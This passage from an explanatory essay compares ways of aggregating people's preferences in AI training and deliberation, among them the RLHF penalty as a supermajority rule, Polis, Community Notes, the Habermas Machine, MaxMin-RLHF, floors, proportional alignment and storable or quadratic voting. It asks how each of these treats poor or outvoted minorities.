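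Reinforcement learning from human feedback already favours one of these, because it penalises the model for straying too far from its original behaviour. Suppose the original model gives answer A 10% of the time and answer B 90% of the time, and a share p of raters prefers A. Under the standard solution with a penalty of weight λ, the trained model gives A more often than B only if

p/(1 − p) > 9^λ

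With λ = 1, A needs the support of more than 90% of raters. With λ = 0.5 it needs 75%, and with λ = 0.1 about 55%. The penalty therefore works like a supermajority rule that favours whatever the model did before, although developers presumably don't choose λ with voting thresholds in mind.

This could protect or harm a minority. In the college chatbot example, suppose that 80% of raters would rather not see information about the Pell Grant for low-income students. If the original model mentions the grant in 90% of its answers and λ is 1, the trained model still mentions it in 69% of them. If the original model mentions it in 10%, the trained model does so in only 3%. The difference comes from the text that the model learned from before anyone rated its answers, since the poorer students' votes are the same in both cases. With λ = 0.1, even the model that started at 90% would almost never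 mention the grant.

A more basic status quo is having no AI system at all. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should first have a say in whether a system is authorised, since people may consider some uses harmful whatever the design. If a new system needed two thirds of votes, those who expected to lose from it could block it with more than a third. If the system were already in use, they would need two thirds to remove it. Developers therefore gain an advantage by releasing a product before asking anyone, because it becomes the status quo.

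### Giving each group a say

An alternative to a higher overall threshold is to require support from every group separately. In the 1840s, the American politician John C. Calhoun argued for such a rule, which he called "concurrent majorities". Equal numbers of northern and southern states in the Senate gave the South something close to a veto until the 1850s, which helped it defend slavery. Such rules protect only the groups they recognise, and enslaved people were not among the groups whose consent counted.

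On Polis, an online platform for large consultations, participants submit short statements and choose agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software then uses these votes to sort participants into groups that tend to vote alike. *Habermolt* (2026), a study of AI representatives, contrasts Polis with methods that produce a single consensus statement, on the grounds that the strength of Polis is revealing how people disagree.

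Polis also ranks statements by what it calls group-informed consensus. For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees, and then multiplies the estimates:

score = (1 + A₁)/(2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂)/(2 + N₂) × …

N is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement, and A is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 prevent estimates of 0% or 100% when only a few people have voted, and they make little difference in large groups. The next table omits them and compares two statements in a population split into groups of 80% and 20%.

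| | Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Total agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Statement 2 | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but Statement 2 scores more than four times as high. The smaller group affects the product as much as the larger one, despite having a quarter as many members. Persuading another 10% of the smaller group to accept Statement 1 would double the statement's score.

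How much this helps the poorest depends on who is in the smaller group. The product protects the group's members if they are poor and Statement 1 would cut their benefits, but it also protects them if they are rich and Statement 1 would tax them to help everyone else.

The poorest may also not form a group of their own. Suppose they are 10% of participants, and the software groups them with another 40% who vote like them on most questions. If all of the poorest reject a statement that everyone else supports, agreement is 80% in their group and 100% in the other. The product is 0.80, twice that of Statement 2.

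Platforms like Polis can include far more people than a citizens' assembly. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that these platforms handle votes better than what people write, and may miss the reasons behind a disagreement. A poor participant who rejects a proposal because of its cost would look the same as someone who rejects it on principle, though a small change to the proposal might win over the poor participant.

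### Community Notes

The social network X uses a related method to decide which notes to show under misleading posts. Contributors to its Community Notes programme write the notes and rate each other's. A note needs approval from people who usually disagree, so a large group of like-minded raters should not be able to get a note shown on its own.

The basic formula predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

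r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

where μ is the overall average, i_u measures how generous the user is, and f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. If the user and the note are on the same side, their product is positive and the formula expects a higher rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's approval after allowing for viewpoint. In the basic version, X shows a note if i_n is at least 0.40, on a scale where a fully helpful rating counts as 1.

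In effect, i_n is based on the predicted rating from someone in the exact middle of the scale. Suppose the two statements in the table above were notes, the groups' viewpoints were +1 and −1, and μ was 0.2. If we ignore differences in generosity, the predicted rating in the middle would be 0.5 for the first note and 0.625 for the second. Subtracting μ gives scores of 0.30 and about 0.43, so only the second note would appear.

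This result depends on where the middle is. If the larger group were at +0.25 and the smaller one at −1, the predicted ratings in the middle would be 0.74 and 0.64, the same as each note's overall agreement rate. Both notes would appear, and the one that the smaller group rejected would score higher. The software discourages this by penalising large values of i_n more heavily than large viewpoint values, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a small group counts as much as a large one.

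A single scale also captures only one kind of disagreement. If raters divide mainly into left and right, a note could win approval from both sides even though nearly all the poorest raters objected to it.

The approach seems to work for its original purpose. The review by Tessler and colleagues cites research that found Community Notes effective at identifying low-quality information. Its main drawback is inaction. Most proposed notes never win enough support across groups to appear, and the status quo is that a misleading post stays up without one. If an AI could adopt only policies that won approval across groups, people who needed a quick change would face the same difficulty as under a supermajority rule.

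### The Habermas Machine

Polis and Community Notes choose among statements that people have written. A system that writes new ones might find a compromise that nobody has proposed. In the largest test of this idea, with over 5,700 participants in the UK, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write statements that a whole group would endorse (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). They called the system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who developed a theory of how people reach agreement through rational discussion.

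Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and the system produced group statements in three steps:

- One language model wrote 16 candidate statements based on the opinions.
- A second model predicted how each participant would rank the candidates. The researchers had trained it on earlier participants' rankings, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as ordinary reward models.
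- A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner.

The system repeated this process to produce several statements. The participants ranked these themselves, and the same voting rule picked the winner. The participants then wrote criticisms of the winning statement. The system used these criticisms to write revised statements, which the participants also ranked.

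The Schulze method compares candidate statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other by a majority wins, and if the majorities form a cycle, the method compares the strength of chains of victories. It also stops similar statements from splitting the vote. But it gives a minority no special protection. If three people out of five rank the same statement first, that statement wins, even if the other two rank it last. A minority can be protected only by the choice of statements on offer, or by people in the majority who prefer a compromise.

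To test the system, the researchers had one person in each of 75 groups write group statements, with a bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for the AI's statements being longer.

In three groups of experiments, participants preferred the statement revised using the criticisms over the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a later version because they have put in more effort by then, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people in which some of the later statements ignored the criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher than those that ignored them.

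### How minority views fared

The researchers measured each side's influence by converting opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then placing each text on a line between a plain "agree" and a plain "disagree". The minority made up 29% of participants on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Each member of the minority had nearly 40% more influence on the revised statements than each member of the majority, probably because the initial statements suited the majority and most of the useful criticism came from the minority.

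This is encouraging, but the measure is imprecise. Where a person's written opinion fell on the line accounted for only 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed. A statement could also move along the line by describing the minority's concerns more fully while still recommending what the majority wanted.

The comparison with human mediators is weaker evidence that AI is better for minorities. A group of 155 outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's perspective, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view. The comparison also had no round of criticism, the stage at which the minority gained extra weight, and human mediators might have responded to criticism just as well.

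People's opinions moved towards the majority's. In the main experiments, groups were divided at the start of 803 of 1,047 discussions. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of those divided groups, depending on the experiment, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If people had changed sides at random, minorities should have grown more often than majorities, because there are more people in the majority who could switch. The pull towards the majority may therefore be stronger than it appears from these figures.

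This could mean that the majority had better arguments, or that people gave way once they saw they were outnumbered. The researchers found that opinions didn't move further towards the majority in groups that saw more majority-leaning statements, so repetition alone probably wasn't the cause. When 372 other participants only read each other's opinions, without a mediator, their groups became no more united. The mediated process therefore had some effect beyond that of reading other people's opinions, but these results don't show whether people were persuaded or felt pressure to agree.

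The system performed similarly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, who discussed nine political questions over three weeks. Support for raising the minimum wage rose from 77% to 85%. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, though this second change could be due to chance. Deliberation of this kind therefore does not obviously increase or reduce support for policies that might help poorer people.

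In this study, the minority on each question was whoever disagreed with most of their group, so someone could be in the minority on Brexit and in the majority on prisons. The figure of 0.36 is an average over such people, and we can infer little from it about a group that loses on nearly every question, or one that is poor. Participants also had no money at stake. They only had to endorse a text, which is easier to agree on than how to divide a budget.

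### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

Several critics object to treating agreement as the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), argues that the design does not allow a discussion to end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from Volpe, who reads Habermas as treating openness to agreement as a condition for good discussion rather than its purpose. The researchers reply that a statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing all its conclusions. That reply is reasonable for a summary, but it would be less convincing if a government used high endorsement as evidence that the minority had accepted a policy.

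Palomo Hernández also objects that participants had no control over the agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples written by the researchers, who then removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could use the machine to discuss questions of its own choosing, so this is a criticism of the experiment more than of the machine.

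The lack of contact between participants is harder to fix. Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) that real deliberation builds trust and mutual respect, which the study did not measure. Sætra also worries that people who see an AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. Privacy lets members of a minority say what they think without facing hostility, but it also keeps them from discovering that others share their view, which is how outvoted people usually begin to organise.

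In their 2026 paper, several of the system's developers also warn that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for groups that were rare in its training data, or for people who write in non-standard English. Such errors effectively miscount people's votes, and they could affect poorer participants more often. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions made on their behalf so that they can correct them. They also note that the voting rule is a separate part of the system, so developers could replace it with one that gives minorities more weight.

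Larger groups would bring another problem, because a statement that a thousand people can all endorse may say very little. The developers propose to divide 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, combine the tables into ten clusters, and then combine the clusters. This would let people check the result at every stage, but it could distort the balance of opinion. If each stage followed the majority, a view held by four people at every table would disappear in the first round, despite having 400 supporters. A different view could win with only 216 supporters, if they were six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine doesn't follow the majority this strictly, and a round of criticism at each stage would help. Even so, a poor minority scattered across the tables would have to make its case 100 times, usually with only one or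 two people at each table.

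## Objectives that protect the worst-off or share influence

Requiring a supermajority or cross-group approval still rewards an AI for winning support, but the AI needs more of it, or needs it from more kinds of people. Instead of rewarding support, developers could train the AI to serve whichever group is doing worst, give each opinion influence in proportion to how many people hold it, or let people put extra weight on the decisions that matter most to them.

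### Training for the worst-served group

A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons learns an average, and small groups with unusual preferences are furthest from it. Suppose 10% of raters choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the rest choose A 20% of the time. Overall, raters then choose A in 27% of comparisons, which is 7 percentage points from the majority's rate and 63 from the minority's.

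Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, derive a general version of this, a lower limit on how badly a single reward model fits a group u:

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here φ* denotes the parameters of the reward model that best fits everybody, and φ_u those that best fit the group alone. The group's share of the raters is η, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe an answer. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. The misfit is therefore larger for groups that are smaller or more distinctive, and collecting more comparisons from the same mix of people doesn't remove it. A second bound extends the result from the reward model to the language model trained with it.

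The paper calls this an impossibility result, but its benchmark is demanding. It compares what a group gets with what it would get from a model trained for that group alone, which is the group's best available outcome. If two groups want incompatible answers, no single model can give both groups their best outcome.

The proposed alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages:

- Sorting the raters: the method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to its own raters, and repeats both steps until the groups settle.
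- Training the language model: at each step, the method finds the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

The objective is maximin with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model:

maximise over π: min over u of E[r_u] − λ × KL(π, π₀)

where π is the trained model, π₀ the original, E[r_u] the average score from group u's reward model, KL a measure of how far π has moved, and λ the weight of the penalty.

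In a small test, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

A larger test used GPT-4 to imitate raters from three pairs of groups. A single reward model predicted the smaller group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but 42% when the other group was ten times as large. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. The figures are averages over the three pairs.

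| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups equal | 55% | 53% |
| One reward model, 2 to 1 | 56% | 48% |
| One reward model, 6 to 1 | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, 10 to 1 | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

With unequal groups, ordinary training left the smaller group worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF avoided this without making the larger group worse off. However, the paper describes sorting raters from two equal-sized groups, so the fairest comparison is probably with the first row. By that comparison, the smaller group gains about 4 points instead of 12. Each figure for a single pair is also based on only 50 test prompts.

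### When the worst-served group is small

If MaxMin-RLHF learned its reward models from equal groups, these results are weak evidence about small minorities. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the film review test with minorities of different sizes and found that a minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority.

MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences from that group's comparisons alone. The guaranteed accuracy improves with the square root of the number of comparisons, so if a group supplies 100 comparisons out of 10,000, the possible error in its reward model is about ten times what it would be with all 10,000. The method may then optimize for an inaccurate estimate of what the minority wants.

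Their remedy is to learn the features of good answers from everybody, and to use each group's comparisons only to learn how much weight that group puts on each feature. They tested this on film reviews and on school maths problems, where the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted long, step-by-step explanations. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared features | Maths, MaxMin-RLHF | Maths, shared features |
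|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Preferences known exactly | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing features helped the smallest minorities most. In the maths test it did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the group then had enough data of its own. Neither method came close to the score possible with known preferences.

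It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because people's comparisons of answers don't show whether one person is more satisfied than another. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that in their setting, the group with the lowest score is the one whose ideal model would spread its answers most widely. That group could have weak preferences rather than be badly served, so training could concentrate on people who hardly mind what they get. Their guarantee also requires much more data as the groups become harder to tell apart. Halving the relevant difference between groups can raise the requirement sixteenfold.

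### Floors

Maximin puts no limit on how much everyone else can lose to help the worst-off person. Suppose one policy gives 999 people 50 each and the last person 10, while another gives the 999 people 12 each and the last person 11. Under maximin, the second policy is better, even though 999 people each get 38 less so that one person can get 1 more.

A floor is more moderate. It guarantees people a minimum and leaves everything else to another rule, such as a majority vote. In the example, a floor of 10 would allow the first policy.

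The worked example of the Meltzer–Richard model shows how different the two can be. Suppose voters may choose only tax rates that give a person who earns nothing at least 20% of what mean income would be without tax. The median voter wants 18%, which is too low to meet this floor, so the lowest rate that meets it wins.

| Rule | Tax rate | Transfer | Wellbeing of the median earner | Average wellbeing |
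|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 18% | 0.147 | 0.411 | 0.484 |
| Majority vote with a floor of 0.20 | 28% | 0.200 | 0.405 | 0.462 |
| Maximin | 50% | 0.250 | 0.348 | 0.375 |

Under the floor, the poorest receive 80% of the largest possible transfer, at a tax rate not much above half the maximin rate. The median earner loses very little and is still better off than with no tax, which is not true under maximin. The floor therefore seems much easier to defend to the people who pay for it.

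A floor works only if it can be met. No tax in the example could fund a transfer of 0.26, and several groups' floors may be impossible to meet together. *Projection Optimization* (2025) addresses this problem in preference training. Each group has a target set, the combinations of scores it would accept. One version of the method looks for the model closest to satisfying every group at once. Another minimises a weighted sum of the groups' squared distances from their target sets.

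A floor that can be missed is a compromise between groups rather than a guarantee, and the weights can bring back the original problem. Suppose two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population, and each wants its preferred answer at least 60% of the time. They can't both get this. If the weights match the population shares, the weighted sum is smallest when the larger group gets its answer 58% of the time and the smaller one 42%. The larger group then falls 2 points short and the smaller one 18, whereas with equal weights both would fall 10 points short.

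### Choosing a rule without knowing your position

The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He expected people to choose principles that put the worst-off first, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the overall return. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people choose a principle to govern an AI.

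Five online studies included 2,508 people. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different quality, and chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with good fields. The main comparison was between participants who knew which field they had when they chose and those who did not. In the real-time version of the game, each option mainly helped two of the four players, so a vote among four selfish players who knew their fields would have been a tie.

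Not knowing their own position made people more likely to favor the disadvantaged. It multiplied the odds by 9.3 in the first study, and by 2.6 and 2.2 in the two largest. The larger studies are a better guide because the first estimate is very imprecise. If 50% of people would otherwise favor the disadvantaged, multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise that share to about 72%.

In the fifth study, the researchers called the two options "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The effect was no longer statistically significant. That study was small and could have missed a moderate effect, but part of the support for the worst-off may come from participants reading the words "most disadvantaged".

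Choices made behind the veil were also fairly stable. After the game, the researchers gave people a new position and asked what they would choose next time. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged but now stood to gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. However, the second choice was hypothetical, so people gave up nothing by keeping their first one.

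People behind the veil of ignorance mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choices, and in the first study, mentioning fairness predicted people's choices far better than their attitude to risk did. They gave the explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

The experiment offered participants only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues found support for maximisation combined with a guaranteed minimum, which resembles a floor. The AI's help was also a windfall, so giving it to the disadvantaged took away nothing that others had already harvested.

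These results suggest that a majority might vote to protect the worst-off if it voted on the AI's objective before anyone knew who would benefit. That is hard to arrange in a real society, where people already know whether they are rich or poor. And an AI trained afterwards on ordinary votes would learn what people want once they know their positions.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Another approach doesn't ask who is worst off. It gives every opinion a share of the outcomes that matches its share of the population.

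Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from a near tie. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, both RLHF without a penalty and Nash learning give the first answer every time. If two people in a hundred switch from the first answer to the second, both methods give the second every time.

Their main requirement, population-proportional alignment, is that for every answer k

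π(k) / w(k) ≥ α

where w(k) is the share of people whose favourite is k, and π(k) is how often the AI gives it. When α is 1, every group gets at least its full share. When α is 0.5, every group gets at least half of it. Majority methods can have an α of zero, because the AI may never give some people's favourite. The definition ignores second choices, so it doesn't protect a group from getting an answer it hates the rest of the time.

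Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's preferences, satisfies the requirement perfectly. But developers usually can't implement it, because they have pairwise comparisons rather than lists of favourites, and comparisons don't contain enough information.

Two imaginary towns, each with two equal groups, illustrate this.

| | Half the people rank | The other half rank | Favourites |
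|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A | A 50%, C 50% |
| Town 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B | B 50%, C 50% |

In both towns, every comparison splits 50:50, so no amount of comparison data can show which town the raters live in. But B is the favourite of half the people in Town 2 and of nobody in Town 1.

This also limits what any method that uses only comparisons can guarantee. If there are M possible answers, the method must give at least one of them no more than 1/M of the time. There is always a population in which half the people prefer that answer to all others and every comparison is a tie. Proportionality requires giving their favourite half the time, so they get at most 2/M of their proportional share. With 20 possible answers, no such method can guarantee an α above 0.1 in every population.

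Kim and colleagues instead calculate the largest share that each answer's supporters could have. Someone whose favourite is A will choose A in every comparison. If A wins only 40% of comparisons against its strongest rival, at most 40% of people can have it as their favourite. The method calls this upper limit u, and gives each answer in proportion to it:

π(k) = u(k) / (sum of all the u's)

In the earlier example, 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. The upper limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and zero for C, so the AI gives A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never, which is exactly proportional. In both imaginary towns, it gives each answer a third of the time, including the one that is nobody's favourite.

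The method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can get its favourite at most (1 + w)/2 of the time. A group with 51% of the population could get its favourite at most about 76% of the time, while under majority methods it could get it every time.

The proportional method gets lower majority approval than RLHF. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but its α was zero. The proportional method won 60% of the time, with an α of 0.49, which was better than the 0.26 that the upper limits would typically have guaranteed. Adjusting a setting moves the method gradually from proportional sharing towards the majority's choice.

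The results for language models were weaker. The next table compares the method with direct preference optimization (DPO) on a small Qwen model, and gives each one's win rate against the model before this training.

| Test | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | α, proportional | α, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
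| Writing style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

In the colour test, the worst-served group got only 9% of its proportional share, and the win rate fell substantially. The gain was also tiny for expertise. Measurement is part of the problem, since GPT-4.1 had to judge which group each answer suited in the last two tests. So far, the evidence that the idea works is stronger for short lists than for chatbots.

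Even perfect proportionality can fail to help the people it is meant to help. Suppose 20% of the students using a college chatbot are poor and need to hear about a grant. A proportional chatbot would mention the grant in 20% of its answers, but it would do so at random, so four out of five poor students who asked once would not hear about it.

### Sharing a budget by averaging

People can divide a budget, so they don't need a lottery to settle it. Macías, in *Democracy beyond majoritarianism*, suggests that parliaments should settle some budgets by having every member propose a complete division and averaging the proposals. If a tenth of the members propose giving a charity 20% of the budget and the rest propose giving it nothing, the charity gets 2%.

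Averaging groups' proposals could do a lot for an outvoted group. When the poor, the middle and the rich vote on how to divide $90, any two can leave the third with nothing. If they average their proposals instead, and each group asks for all the money, each gets $30.

But averaging rewards people for asking for too much. If the poor propose an equal split while the other two groups each ask for all $90, the poor get $10 and the others get $40 each. Averaging also gives each group influence only in proportion to its size, so a very small group in great need would still get very little.

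### Saving votes for what matters most

A series of votes can record how strongly people feel about each issue, which a single vote can't. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, which give each person a stock of votes to divide as they like among several yes-or-no decisions. An outvoted group can then save its votes for the issue it cares about most.

Suppose three people form a majority and two a minority on both of two issues. The table shows what each person gains from winning.

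| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three in the majority | 1 | 5 |
| Each of the two in the minority | 5 | 1 |

With one vote per person on each issue, the majority wins both and the total gain is 18. If each person can instead divide two votes freely between the issues, the minority can put all four of its votes on the first. Unless the majority puts most of its votes there too, the minority wins the first issue, the majority wins the second, and the total gain rises to 25.

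The majority could still win both issues by casting five votes on the first and one on the second, but that would be risky because the minority could switch to the second issue and win it by four votes to one. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman find that a minority wins only when it feels strongly and the majority doesn't. The total benefit therefore falls only slightly or even rises, and their experiments confirmed the predictions.

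Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues tested a simple version in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (2008). They asked voters in Columbia University's 2006 student elections to rank the contests by importance, then estimated what would have happened if each voter had one bonus vote. When the minority felt particularly strongly, it had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it won, the total benefit rose in 85% to 95% of cases. The minority's gains were modest, but the rest of the electorate lost very little.

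Macías proposed a variant in which people lose only the votes they cast for the winning side, and everyone then shares those votes equally. A group that keeps losing would build up votes until it could win something. In simulations, this variant came close to the best total outcome, but simulated voters may be more patient than real ones.

Storable votes are least useful to a group that has a lot at stake in every decision, because using more votes on one issue leaves fewer for the others. A majority that controls the agenda could also keep proposing cuts to the minority's benefits, so that the minority uses up its votes defending what it already has.

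### Making extra votes more expensive

With storable votes, people are tempted to put all their votes on one issue. Quadratic voting discourages this by requiring more credits for each extra vote on an issue. Casting n votes uses n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. People keep adding votes until the next one is worth less to them than the credits it takes, so someone with twice as much at stake casts about twice as many.

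In the first example of this kind, persons 1, 2 and 3 each gained 1 from policy A, and persons 4 and 5 each gained 2 from policy B. Majority rule chose A. Under quadratic voting, the first three might buy one vote each and the other two might buy two votes each. B then wins by four votes to three, the same result as weighting each vote by the voter's stake. Voters can still exaggerate their stakes, but only by spending more credits.

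The result depends on what a credit is worth to each voter. Suppose people pay for credits with money, and persons 4 and 5 are so poor that a dollar matters four times as much to them as to the others. If they can buy fractions of votes, they each buy half a vote, and A wins by three votes to one. Votes meant to reflect how strongly people feel would then partly reflect their wealth.

Giving everyone the same number of credits and banning their sale avoids this. But the credits then show only which issues matter most to each person, not who has more at stake overall. Someone at risk of eviction has no more credits than someone whose biggest concern is the colour of the buses. Macías accepts a similar limit for storable votes. In his view, treating everyone as equally sensitive is a political decision that follows from "one person, one vote".

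Organised groups can also exploit this rule by splitting votes among their members. One person needs 16 credits to cast four votes, but four people who cast one vote each need only 4 credits in total. One person with four accounts can do the same. This would be a serious weakness in a system that learned from a chatbot's users, since opening another account is often easy.

### Who defines the groups

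MaxMin-RLHF and group floors need a list of groups, while proportional sharing and quadratic voting can work without one. When protection depends on group averages, people can lose it if they are badly served but the rest of their group is doing well. An average satisfaction of 80% could mean that everyone in the group is fairly satisfied, or that four fifths are completely satisfied and the rest are not satisfied at all.

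Sorting raters by their choices finds people with unusual tastes, who may not be people in need. A poor rater who likes the same writing style as a rich one will end up in the same group. The large test of MaxMin-RLHF also fixed the number of groups at two, which was correct because the researchers had created two. Gopinadh and colleagues also favour keeping different preferences separate during training, but they leave the question of what such clusters mean to later work.

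Developers can instead name the groups in advance, for example by income. With the method that Brodkey and colleagues tested on coffee ratings, developers can name many overlapping groups, because the amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups. The size of each group affects the amount more. For the same accuracy, a group with 1% of the population needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as a group with 10%. The method is also designed to bring every group close to its own best outcome, while maximin optimizes only for whichever group is lowest.

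Deciding which groups to recognize is a political choice as well as a technical one, because under maximin any faction recognized as a separate and dissatisfied group gets priority.

### Minorities that want something harmful

The worst-served users of a chatbot that refuses to help with fraud may well be fraudsters. A maximin objective that counted them as a group would train the chatbot to help them. Proportional sharing would give them less influence, but still some. All of these objectives therefore need limits on which preferences count.

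In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) proposes limiting personalization according to its effects on other people. A model may adapt its tone, format and level of detail to the user. Facts, safety-critical information and rules against content that harms third parties should be the same for everyone. Topics that involve people's values fall in between, and need transparency and user control.

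This test is sensible because it doesn't count disapproval alone as harm. But someone has to apply it, and majorities have often described minorities' religions or relationships as dangerous to society. Gârbacea wants people to set the limits through open deliberation and to be able to challenge them. If a simple majority decided the outcome, a minority would be no better protected than before.

### A different model for each user

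Many conflicts over a chatbot's behaviour exist only because everyone gets the same model. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two answers. Each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any model that treats both types the same averages 0.5, however it mixes the answers. A model with access to each user's type can give everyone the answer they prefer, which raises the average to 1 and removes the need for a vote.

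Gârbacea argues that personalised models would help people with unusual preferences without making the service worse for others. On a benchmark called LaMP, such models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones. That average doesn't show how much of the gain went to minorities. Running many personalised models looks manageable, since one existing system can run thousands of small user-specific adjustments on a single graphics processor.

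Personalising the college chatbot would solve much of the problem that proportional sharing leaves. The chatbot could tell low-income students about the grant without telling everyone else. But it would first have to know which students had low incomes, and new users have no history to learn from. Learning students' preferences also might not reveal what they need, because a student who has never heard of the grant will not have expressed a preference for it.

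The same knowledge can hurt the people it is supposed to help. Gârbacea warns that a system can infer someone's finances from apparently harmless preferences and learn which arguments are most likely to persuade them. A company could use this information to tell a poor student about a grant or to sell the student an expensive loan. Personalised models may also reinforce people's existing views by rarely showing them others.

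Personalisation can't settle decisions whose results people share, such as a tax rate or a budget. If poor, middle-income and rich groups each had a model that faithfully represented their interests, the requests could total $270 when the budget is $90. The groups would still need a rule for deciding who gets less.
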